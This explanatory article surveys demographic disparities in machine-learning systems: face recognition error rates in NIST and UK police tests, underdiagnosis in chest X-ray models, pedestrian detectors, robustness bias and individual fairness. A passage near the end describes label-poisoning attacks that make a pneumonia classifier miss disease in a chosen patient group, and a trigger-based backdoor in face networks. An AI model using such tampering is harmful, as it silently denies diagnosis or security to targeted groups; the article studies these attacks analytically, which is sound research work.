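An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. If 90% of a face authentication system's users belong to one group, and the system wrongly rejects 0.5% of them and 5.5% of everyone else, its overall false rejection rate is only 1%, even though it wrongly rejects people in the minority eleven times as often.

### Which rates should be equal

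Group fairness requires a chosen rate to be about equal across demographic groups. A hospital could ask a diagnostic network to miss the same share of sick patients in every group, to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy patients, or to do both. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the first requirement equal opportunity and the combination equalised odds. The hospital might also want the network's scores to be calibrated, so that in every group, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 have the disease.

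These aims conflict when the disease is more common in one group than in another. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 patients, every patient scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients scoring 0.8 | 500 (400 sick) | 200 (160 sick) |
| Patients scoring 0.2 | 500 (100 sick) | 800 (160 sick) |
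| Sick patients missed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

In this example, a given score corresponds to the same probability of disease in both groups, but a sick patient in group B is two and a half times as likely to go undiagnosed as one in group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict is general. Let p be the share of a group that is sick, a the average score of its sick members and b the average score of its healthy ones. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

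p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, and therefore b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same a and the same b, the equation implies that they also have the same p. The only exception is a perfect network, which gives every sick patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0.

The proof is about average scores, and a clinic can still equalise the false negative and false positive rates by applying different rules to the two groups' scores. An alarm is then less likely to be correct in the group where the disease is rarer. If the network misses 10% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, 90% of alarms are correct in a group where half the patients are sick, but only 50% are correct in a group where one in ten patients is sick.

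Face authentication mostly avoids this problem, because there is no obvious reason for the share of logins that come from impostors to differ between groups. In principle, a face system could have the same false match rate and false non-match rate for every group. In practice, the threshold usually makes this difficult.

### One threshold for everybody

Suppose that when strangers from one group try to pass as each other, their similarity scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 lets through 1 in 10,000 of them. In a second group, the network gives strangers scores that average 0.5 higher, with the same standard deviation. The same threshold is only 3.22 above that group's average, so it lets through 6.4 in 10,000.

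The same half-unit shift has a larger relative effect when the threshold is stricter:

| False matches, first group | False matches, second group | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 in 100 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 |

The last ratio can make the system look bad, but the corresponding absolute gap is less than one in 100,000. Both figures are accurate, so readers need the underlying rates to interpret a ratio.

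This system would fail NIST's identity guidelines, which require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower for every group. Raising the threshold by 0.5 would lower the second group's rate to 1 in 10,000 and the first group's to about 1 in 81,000. But if genuine users in both groups average a score of 6, again with a spread of 1, the system would then reject 3.7% of them instead of 1.1%.

### What the American tests found

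NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects, part of its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photos. Vendors' scores use different scales, so a single threshold can't be used to compare products. Privacy SOS explains that NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give a chosen false match rate for white men, such as 1 in 10,000, and then tested everyone else at that threshold. This is the same calculation as in the example above, applied to real photos.

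In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often 10 to 100 times more common, according to HSToday. A summary from Explore AI Ethics (2019) adds that American Indians had the highest rates in American police photos. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms, though this difference was smaller than the one between races. False matches were also more common for the elderly and children. In mugshots, false non-matches were most common for Asian and American Indian people and least common for white and African American people.

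The industry-friendly think tank ITIF replied that the best products did much better than the headlines implied. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) looked at the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms, with thresholds set to give white men a false match rate of 0.01%. More than half had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. That is still up to three times the rate for white men, but it corresponds to a shift of only about 0.3 in the bell-curve example. ITIF also found at least six accurate identification algorithms that made more false matches for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. Buyers therefore have reason to ask about a specific product at a specific setting instead of assuming that all face recognition is equally biased.

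Algorithms have become more accurate since then, but the gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's figures as of March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate averaged about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. With the top algorithm, about 1 in 50 comparisons between different West African women over 65 produced a false match. The rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50 was 358 times lower, at about 1 in 15,000. If similarity scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations would produce this difference. False non-match rates varied much less.

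The factor of 358 may be misleading. It compares the extremes of many small groups, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the noise worse. NIST also uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and countries differ in their cameras and lighting. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Klare has a commercial interest in a low number, and the article gives no data to support it. But NIST's figures don't show how large the gap is in practice either, since they come from fairly good photos, and the Federation cites some evidence that gaps widen as image quality falls.

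Some developers that submitted several versions between 2018 and 2026 greatly reduced their demographic gaps, while others made no progress or saw them widen. This suggests that the gaps depend partly on choices developers make.

### The algorithm behind the British police database

British police search custody photographs with software from the German firm Cognitec. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, is the most detailed public test of how such a system performs on different groups at different thresholds. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference set and 3,914 for people who were not.

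Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The gaps between demographic groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | Searches that returned a wrong person (threshold 0.8) | Searches that found the right person (threshold 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
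| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

The middle column covers only searches for people who were not in the reference set, so every match is false. With men and women combined, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. The ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself, but the difference is far too big to be chance. It is also not a single effect of race, since Black men had hardly any false matches and Black women had the most.

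False match rates had differed between groups, and raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches for every group. However, the software then missed 17% of the Black men it should have found, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

Police appear to use a threshold of 0.8 or lower. The Home Office's *Summary* reports an over 99% chance of finding the right person at the threshold police use, and in the laboratory's results the rate reaches 99.0% at 0.8. Lower thresholds produce many more false matches. At 0.7, 71.6% of searches for Black women who were not in the reference set returned a false match, compared with 8.4% for white men. Such differences led police chiefs to raise the threshold briefly in 2024.

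In these searches, the risk falls on people whose custody photos come up by mistake, not on the unknown person in the crime photo. Who those people are depends partly on whom the police are looking for. When the laboratory reweighted its results, at a threshold of 0.7, to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, Black women's share of the top wrong candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

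That is true of the raw shares, but the algorithm's bias still matters. In the arrest counts the laboratory used, Black women are about 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the wrong candidates, about nine times their share. White men are 69% of arrests and 29% of wrong candidates. The real disparity may be smaller, because the test's reference set contained as many Black women as white men. The police database presumably contains fewer Black women, and a search is less likely to find a lookalike in a group with fewer photos.

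*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (Biometric Update) reports that the police were running version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its later upgrades have significantly reduced the bias. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

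The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This does not rule out an important difference in error rates, because a test with 401 volunteers can easily miss a gap that would matter over 25,000 searches a month. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the old software returned a wrong person for 1.2% of searches on Black women and 0.0% on white people, but the laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant.

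### What each error does to people

A false non-match locks a legitimate user out, and trying again doesn't help if the cause is the user's own face or an old reference photo. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, worked through the Uber Eats app, which required selfies to confirm who was using the account. Uber suspended Manjang in 2021, citing continued mismatches. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union helped fund a discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024. Uber maintained that people, not only software, reviewed such decisions. The case shows that a false rejection can be much more than an inconvenience when a person's income depends on the check, but it doesn't establish that the software was less accurate for Black users, because no tribunal ruled on it.

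A high false match rate weakens a user's protection without the user being able to notice. A woman whose phone would open for 1 in 50 strangers similar to her sees the same lock screen as a man whose phone would open for 1 in 15,000. Since NIST finds much larger differences between demographic groups in false matches than in false non-matches, user complaints are a poor way to detect the larger disparity.

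Wrongful arrests linked to face recognition come from identification searches, not authentication. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases in the US as of March 2026, mostly involving Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face. No algorithm could have identified anyone reliably from that picture, and police arrested him without other supporting evidence. More recently, police jailed a white woman from Tennessee for nearly six months over a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Nine cases are too few to estimate how the risk differs by race, and they include only mistakes that somebody traced to the software.

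In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how well British forces carry out the manual checks that should catch such mistakes. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR, retrospective facial recognition, is the search of old images), according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article on the same report. Neither account gives the share of those matches that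 were correct. The inspectors' findings weaken the Home Office's earlier claim that manual checks protect the public from the algorithm's bias.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays. One of the labels was "no finding". They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the X-ray was labelled with a disease but the network predicted "no finding", because such a patient might wait longer for treatment. The underdiagnosis rate was generally higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was higher still for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

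Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks were selectively calling these patients healthy, since a network that was worse for them overall would make more errors of both kinds. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) disputes this inference, because a single threshold produces the same pattern whenever disease is less common in one group, as it usually is among the young. Group B in the table above shows this pattern even though the invented network there has perfectly calibrated scores.

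Their other objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists miss disease more often in some groups, the labels are also wrong more often for those groups, which could make the measured gap too large or too small. A network that missed the same cases as the radiologists would be scored as correct on them, because those sick patients would be labeled healthy.

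The objections are good, but they mainly concern the cause of the gap and its remedy. A sick patient whom the network wrongly clears is harmed just as much if the disease is rare in their group. If disease rates explain the gap, a hospital could lower the alarm threshold for that group and accept more false alarms. If the network separates sick from healthy less well in that group, the remedy is better data or a better network. If the labels are at fault, nobody can tell which of these two explanations is true until the test images are relabelled, ideally using a more reliable source such as CT scans.

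Models that learn from reports instead of explicit labels also have unequal error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on chest X-rays from five collections around the world. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and the rates were highest for people in several of these groups, such as Black women. The comparison makes it less likely that the gap is due to X-rays that are difficult for everyone to read, but the gap may still depend on the cut-off score used for each disease. The models' internal representations also contained much information about patients' demographics, which the models could use as a shortcut, though its presence doesn't prove that they do.

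### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

For pedestrians, the fairness question is mainly whether detectors miss people in some groups more often than others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had crowdworkers sort pedestrians in a large American set of driving images into lighter and darker skin tones, then ran standard detectors on the images. Precision was on average about five percentage points lower for people with darker skin. The gap remained after controlling for time of day and whether the pedestrian was partly hidden, so harder scenes did not fully explain it.

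The evidence on age is stronger. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 24 leading detectors on photos with added labels for age and sex. All 24 missed children more often than adults. On average, they also did slightly worse on one sex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 road images, with 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. The first version of their paper, in 2023, reported a detection rate 19.67 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and 7.52 points higher for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people. The skin-tone gap grew in dim, low-contrast scenes. The rates for men and women differed by only 1.1 points. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, puts the gap between adults and children at 20.14 points,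 and its other main finding is gender bias at night rather than skin-tone bias.

The results of these studies are consistent for children but much less so for everything else. Skin tone is hard to judge from a few dozen pixels, particularly at night, and Li and colleagues had far fewer labels for it than for age. Wilson and colleagues found that time of day didn't explain the skin-tone gap, whereas in the 2023 results the gap widened in the dark. Both can be true, since a gap can exist in daylight and widen at night, but a driver's risk assessment would be quite different in the two cases.

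Part of the gap in detection errors between children and adults is probably due to children's smaller size. A 1.1-metre child at 30 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 46 metres. A fair test of whether detectors have learned children's appearance badly would compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image. The cause of the gap hardly matters for road safety, because a car has to stop for the child either way.

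All three studies tested research detectors on single camera frames. Commercial cars track people over time, and many also use lidar, which doesn't depend on visible contrast between a person's skin and the background. A 20-point gap in single frames could nearly disappear as the car approaches, or it could persist if the detector misses the same child in frame after frame. Crash statistics that don't separate victims by age or skin tone can't show which of these happens.

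### Where the gaps come from

The best-known explanation for unequal error rates is that the training data contain too few examples from some groups. A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish those faces, and may therefore give different people similar embeddings. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2011 study that amounts to a natural experiment, in which Western algorithms were more accurate on white faces than on East Asian ones, while the reverse was true of algorithms from East Asia. The evidence is more direct in medicine. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) reports that skin disease networks performed worse on dark skin than on light skin, and that further training on a more varied set of images closed the gap. The gap may still reappear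 on images from another hospital.

A dataset with equal numbers of images from each demographic group can still be unbalanced if the images differ between groups. The face dataset BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame. The Federation concludes that research findings conflict on how much dataset balance matters.

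Poor image quality usually causes a different error, the false non-match. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested eleven commercial camera systems on volunteers. They found that darker skin was associated with lower accuracy, but the effect was smaller for systems that took better pictures. A company whose app locks out dark-skinned users should therefore check its cameras and lighting before it retrains the network.

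Wrong labels can distort both training and testing. Dermatologists, who often write the labels that networks learn from, did worse on dark skin in the dermatology study. For faces, a photo filed under the wrong name can make a correct match count as a false one. But mislabelling can't explain the largest gaps. It would produce a false match rate of 1 in 50 on its own only if 2% of the pairs recorded as different people showed the same person, which is hard to believe for any passport or visa collection.

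In the British police results, some of the unequal errors come from the threshold and some from the network itself. The software gave Asian men higher scores for both correct and incorrect matches, so a single threshold treated them unequally. Raising their threshold to 0.9 would remove nearly the whole gap. The software would then find 99.0% of them with no false matches, compared with 98.8% and none for white men at 0.8. No tested threshold does the same for Black women. At 0.85 the software finds 98.0% of them but returns a wrong person in 1.2% of searches, and at 0.9 it returns no false matches but finds only 90.1%. The network is worse at telling Black women apart, and only a better network can fix that. Each of these groups had no more than 60 volunteers, so the figures are rough.

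Even where separate thresholds would work, someone has to know a person's group before choosing a threshold. A phone could avoid this by setting each owner's threshold according to how closely stored faces of strangers resemble the owner's. Police searching for an unknown person would have to guess that person's race and sex from the picture, and a wrong guess would lead them to apply the wrong threshold. People may also reasonably object to a police system that treats them differently by race, even if the purpose is to make its error rates equal. Groups with equal error rates on clean photos could still differ in how easily a small perturbation changes their results.

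## Groups whose results are easier to overturn

A network can classify everyone in two groups correctly even though one group lies much closer to its decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the result. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues called this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020). Error rates on unperturbed images don't reveal it, because a sick patient who scores just above the alarm threshold counts as correct, the same as one who scores far above it.

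### How to measure the gap

Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to the decision boundary, and let τ be a limit on the size of the perturbation. The robustness bias of a group P is

RB(P, τ) = | share of P with d(x) > τ − share of everyone else with d(x) > τ |

where both shares cover only people the network classifies correctly. A bias of 0 means that perturbations within the limit can overturn equal shares of right answers in P and outside it.

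Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts round and cross-shaped points without mistakes. A perturbation of size τ can change the result for 70% of the round points but only 30% of the crosses. The bias is the difference between these shares, 0.40. A classifier with a different boundary also sorts the same points without mistakes, but the perturbation can change the result for 30% of each group, so its bias is 0. Any test based on error rates would rate the two classifiers as equally good and fair.

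The bias depends on the limit. It is zero when τ is zero, because no right answer is within reach, and zero again when τ is large enough to reach everyone. A vendor could therefore choose a flattering value. To avoid depending on one limit, Nanda and colleagues also plot, for every τ, the share of the group that the network classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary. They then compare the area under this curve with the area for everyone else:

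σ(P) = (A_P − A_rest) / A_rest

A negative σ means that the group is less robust. But σ also reflects differences in accuracy, because the area equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified members. Suppose this distance is 0.5 for everybody, but the network correctly classifies 60% of one group and 75% of the rest. The areas are 0.30 and 0.375, so σ is −0.20 even though the correct results are equally hard to overturn.

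### Two estimates that can disagree

No formula gives d(x) for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds for it. For the upper bound they used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change to the input that changes the network's prediction. For the lower bound they used randomised smoothing.

Bounds may not show which of two groups is more robust. If the distance is between 0.2 and 0.6 for one group and between 0.3 and 0.5 for another, the first group looks more robust by the upper bounds, which come from attacks, and less robust by the lower bounds, which come from smoothing. The order is certain only if one group's upper bound is below the other's lower bound. Smoothing also changes the network, so its bound applies to the smoothed version and not to the original.

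To check their estimates, Nanda and colleagues used a simple linear classifier, for which a formula gives the exact distance. They compared 151 groups from five sets of image labels. Each attack got the direction of the bias right for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right for about half. However, 130 of the groups were classes of everyday things, such as cats, so these figures mostly don't concern groups of people.

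On neural networks, the two attacks agreed with each other about the direction of the bias in 94% of 755 comparisons. This isn't strong evidence that they were right, because both follow the network's gradients and could fail on the same groups. They agreed with smoothing less often:

| Images | DeepFool agrees with smoothing | Carlini-Wagner agrees with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adience (faces) | 83% | 80% |
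| UTKFace (faces) | 74% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 54% | 54% |

For about a quarter of the comparisons on UTKFace, then, the choice of method decided which group looked worse off.

### Results by race and sex

The networks in the face experiments predicted a person's age bracket. On UTKFace, a collection of about 23,700 photos labelled by race, sex and age, faces labelled Black were less robust than others in every network tested, and faces labelled Asian were more robust. Differences by sex were much smaller, and the networks showed hardly any on Adience. The linear classifier showed a bias on UTKFace with respect to Black people but not women.

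Some of the bias came from earlier training on everyday photos. Networks trained this way already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face photos, and these differences could last until the end of training. A network trained only on faces showed almost no differences after the first pass, when it was still little better than guessing.

These results don't carry over directly to face authentication, because guessing ages is a different task from comparing two faces. The networks were also not very accurate, guessing correctly 66% to 71% of the time on UTKFace and about half the time on Adience.

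A more recent experiment, described in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), suggests the opposite. It tested attacks that make AI models mistake one celebrity for another. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time between two white or two South Asian celebrities, but at most 29% of the time when either celebrity was Black. The test included only three Black, three white and two South Asian people, far too few for a conclusion about race. The results are also not directly comparable, because these attacks had to make a model identify a face as one chosen person, which can be hard even when it is easy to make the model identify the face as somebody else.

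### Noise, blur and snow

In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested how natural perturbations affect the face detectors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell as online services. Detection is the first step in face authentication. They made 75 damaged copies of each of 66,662 photos from four collections, using the noise, blur, weather and digital damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original.

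| Comparison | Photo collection | Error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminine-presenting and masculine-presenting people | Adience | 18.8% and 19.8% |
| | Casual Conversations | 8.9% and 9.6% |
| | MIAP | 13.7% and 15.4% |
| | UTKFace | About 9.0% for both |
| Lighter and darker skin | Casual Conversations | 8.5% and 9.7% |
| Bright and dim light | Casual Conversations | 7.8% and 12.5% |

Every service made more errors on older people in every collection. The odds of an error were 31% higher on Adience and 38% higher on MIAP for the oldest group than for the youngest. In the other two collections, the likelihood of an error rose by only 2% to 3% for each decade of age.

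Dooley and colleagues summarise their results by saying that errors were 20% to 60% higher for the disadvantaged groups. The averages in the table show smaller gaps for gender presentation and skin type, either zero or between 5% and 14%. The gap was wider in some subgroups. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, the detectors made about 35% more errors on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people.

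Dim light raised the error rate by 60%, far more than skin type did. It also narrowed the skin-type gap, from 9% higher odds of an error for darker skin in bright scenes to 3% in dim ones. In the 2023 results on pedestrian detectors, the skin-tone gap grew in dim scenes, but the narrowing here means one can't assume that bad conditions always widen a gap.

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added three academic detectors and measured how well the boxes drawn around faces in the damaged photos matched those in the originals. The detectors did worse on masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, and worse on feminine-presenting people in four. All six detectors did worse on darker skin. The commercial detectors were no less biased than the academic ones, whose developers had made no attempt at fairness.

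The result for gender is surprising because NIST found more false matches for women. The same person can evidently be at a disadvantage in one step of a face system and an advantage in another. Dooley and colleagues speculate that hair makes feminine-presenting heads larger in the picture, but they had no data to test this.

Both studies treat the detector's answer on the clean photo as the truth, so a detector that misses a face in the original and in all 75 damaged copies is counted as making no errors. The figures therefore measure how stable the answers are, and a group's answers could be stable but often wrong. The photos were also damaged digitally, and the commercial results date from May 2021. In face authentication, a missed face keeps the owner out but doesn't let an impostor in.

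### False labels for chosen groups

An attacker can also create a gap between groups by tampering with the training data. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia, using a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they chose one group, such as patients under 20, and changed between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They left the images and the test labels unchanged.

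This attack targets training, so the attacker doesn't need to alter a patient's scan once the network is in use. The image hashes that Finlayson and colleagues recommend wouldn't expose it, because they detect changes to the image but not to its label. Adversarial training wouldn't help either, because the network would learn to keep giving the wrong answer even when the scan is slightly altered.

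Kulkarni and colleagues scored each group's vulnerability by how steeply its rate of missed pneumonia rose, relative to the overall rate, as they added false labels. The table gives the scores for three network designs.

| Targeted group | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
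| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| Female | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Male | 3.59 | 4.31 | 5.48 |

Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group in all three designs. Female patients were more vulnerable than male patients in one design and less vulnerable in the other two, so the study doesn't support a general claim about sex. With DenseNet121, males under 20 had the highest score of any subgroup (3.16) and females under 20 the lowest (−0.18). However, the test set had only 137 images of females under 20, so this may be noise.

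Some of the difference between age groups is probably due to the scoring. The overall miss rate includes the targeted group, so it rises more when that group is large. If misses rise by ten points in a group that makes up 42% of the patients with pneumonia, the overall rate rises by about four points, leaving a gap of six. For a group that makes up 8%, the gap would be nine. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried two other scores, and small groups were much more vulnerable on both (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 with group size). The score they chose showed no clear link with size.

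They call the attack undetectable because the network's overall performance barely changes. But young patients' miss rate rose above the average only after the attack had falsified somewhere between 50% and 75% of their pneumonia labels. A developer who compared miss rates by age would notice this if the labels used for checking were genuine. In the experiments, however, the attack also changed labels in the validation set, the images a developer uses to check a network during training.

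A backdoor is a more selective kind of tampering that makes the network misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the image. *FIDA* (2026) describes one for face networks and reports that its effect was not completely uniform across five race groups. Its triggers include glasses, facial hair and lip colour, so people could set it off by accident, possibly more often in some groups than in others. The paper doesn't measure how often this would happen.

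### Similar treatment for similar people

Individual fairness sounds like the absence of robustness bias but is a different requirement. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined it as treating similar people similarly. Their definition needs a distance d(x, y), from 0 to 1, for how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. If M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, the requirement is

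D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people

where D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. With only two outcomes, it is the difference in the chance of approval. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, a lender may give them approval chances of 70% and 78%, but not 70% and 85%.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines both properties by the same rule: if two inputs are within ε of each other, their outputs must be within δ. The two properties differ only in the measure of similarity they use.

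| Requirement | Two inputs are similar if |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial robustness | their pixels are nearly the same |
| Semantic robustness | another network judges that they show similar things |
| Individual fairness | they describe people with similar features |

Robustness bias compares groups, while individual fairness compares pairs of people, so a model can satisfy one without the other. Suppose two people count as similar if they are at most 0.3 apart. If everyone in two groups is 0.2 from the boundary, there is no robustness bias, but similar people just across the boundary get a different result. If one group is 0.4 from the boundary and the other 0.8, everyone gets the same result as anyone similar to them. But a perturbation of 0.6 could overturn every result in the first group and none in the second, which is a robustness bias of 1.

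Choosing the distance is the hard part of individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework", and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose one and publish it for debate. If equally ill patients from two groups are far apart under a badly chosen distance, a hospital can treat them very differently and still comply with the rule.

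*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) discusses asking a panel of experts to rate the similarity of a sample of pairs of people. This is practical, but no sample can guarantee fairness for all the pairs the experts didn't see.

For photos, comparing pixels doesn't work. Two pictures of one person under different lamps can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of two people under the same lamp. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, instead used an image generator that turns each photo into a list of numbers z and can turn the list back into a photo. To find the direction a that stands for pale skin, one method averages the lists of photos with and without it and takes the difference. The people similar to z are then all the points

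z + t × a, with t between −ε and ε

which should show the same face with lighter or darker skin. Smoothing can then certify that the classifier gives the same answer along the whole line. With this method, the team could certify up to 90% more individuals than with the methods they compared it to. The certificate is only as good as the generator, though. If moving along a also changes the hair or the shape of the nose, the certificate covers a different comparison from the one the regulator had in mind.

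*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses a simpler test that requires no proof, switching one attribute of each image and counting how often the prediction changes. The test needs only pairs of images, but somebody still has to decide which attribute shouldn't affect the prediction.

### Whether a short distance is a harm

Being close to the decision boundary harms people only when a perturbation pushes their inputs across it. Nanda and colleagues measured distance in the worst direction, and random noise almost never moves an input that way. A group that is closer to the boundary in that direction may therefore be no worse off in bad light. For natural perturbations, it makes more sense to compare groups' errors under the perturbation itself, as Dooley and colleagues did.

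The distance to the decision boundary also doesn't show how much harm a changed result would do. Crossing the boundary can mean a missed cancer for one patient and an unnecessary second scan for another. Robustness bias gives both errors the same weight unless the tester measures sick and healthy patients separately. It also leaves out people whom the network already gets wrong, who benefit from being near the boundary because a small change can correct the result. For example, a phone owner whose face scores just below the threshold can unlock the phone by moving to a brighter spot.

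A face match that is hard to overturn can leave a person with less privacy. Some tools alter photos so that face recognition can't identify the people in them. *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that these tools work less well for minority groups. *Fairly Private* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ordinary blurring and pixelation. White women were the hardest to recognise afterwards and so the best protected, while pixelation protected non-white women least.

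Robustness bias matters most when an attacker can choose the victim, even though these objections rule out treating it as a measure of harm. An impostor who wants any bank account will look for the accounts that are easiest to break into. If most of those belong to one group, that group will suffer most of the thefts, even if the system's ordinary error rates are equal across groups. The relevant distance is how far an impostor's face is from being accepted, which the age-guessing experiments didn't measure.

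## Whether training for robustness and training for fairness conflict

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, and other changes to training can spread its errors more evenly across groups. Several studies report that adversarial training makes errors less even across groups, that training for even errors makes a network easier to fool, and that a network trained to be fair at one hospital can be unfair at another. It is less clear how far these results apply to people, because in some of the best-known experiments the groups were classes such as cats and cars.

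### Adversarial training and the classes it hurts most

For *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photos in each class. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It made a network trained in the ordinary way misclassify every photo in the four classes below.

| Class | Error on unaltered photos, ordinary training | Error on unaltered photos, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
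| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(Other passages of the paper put the 34.8% for cats at 32.8% or 33.8%.)

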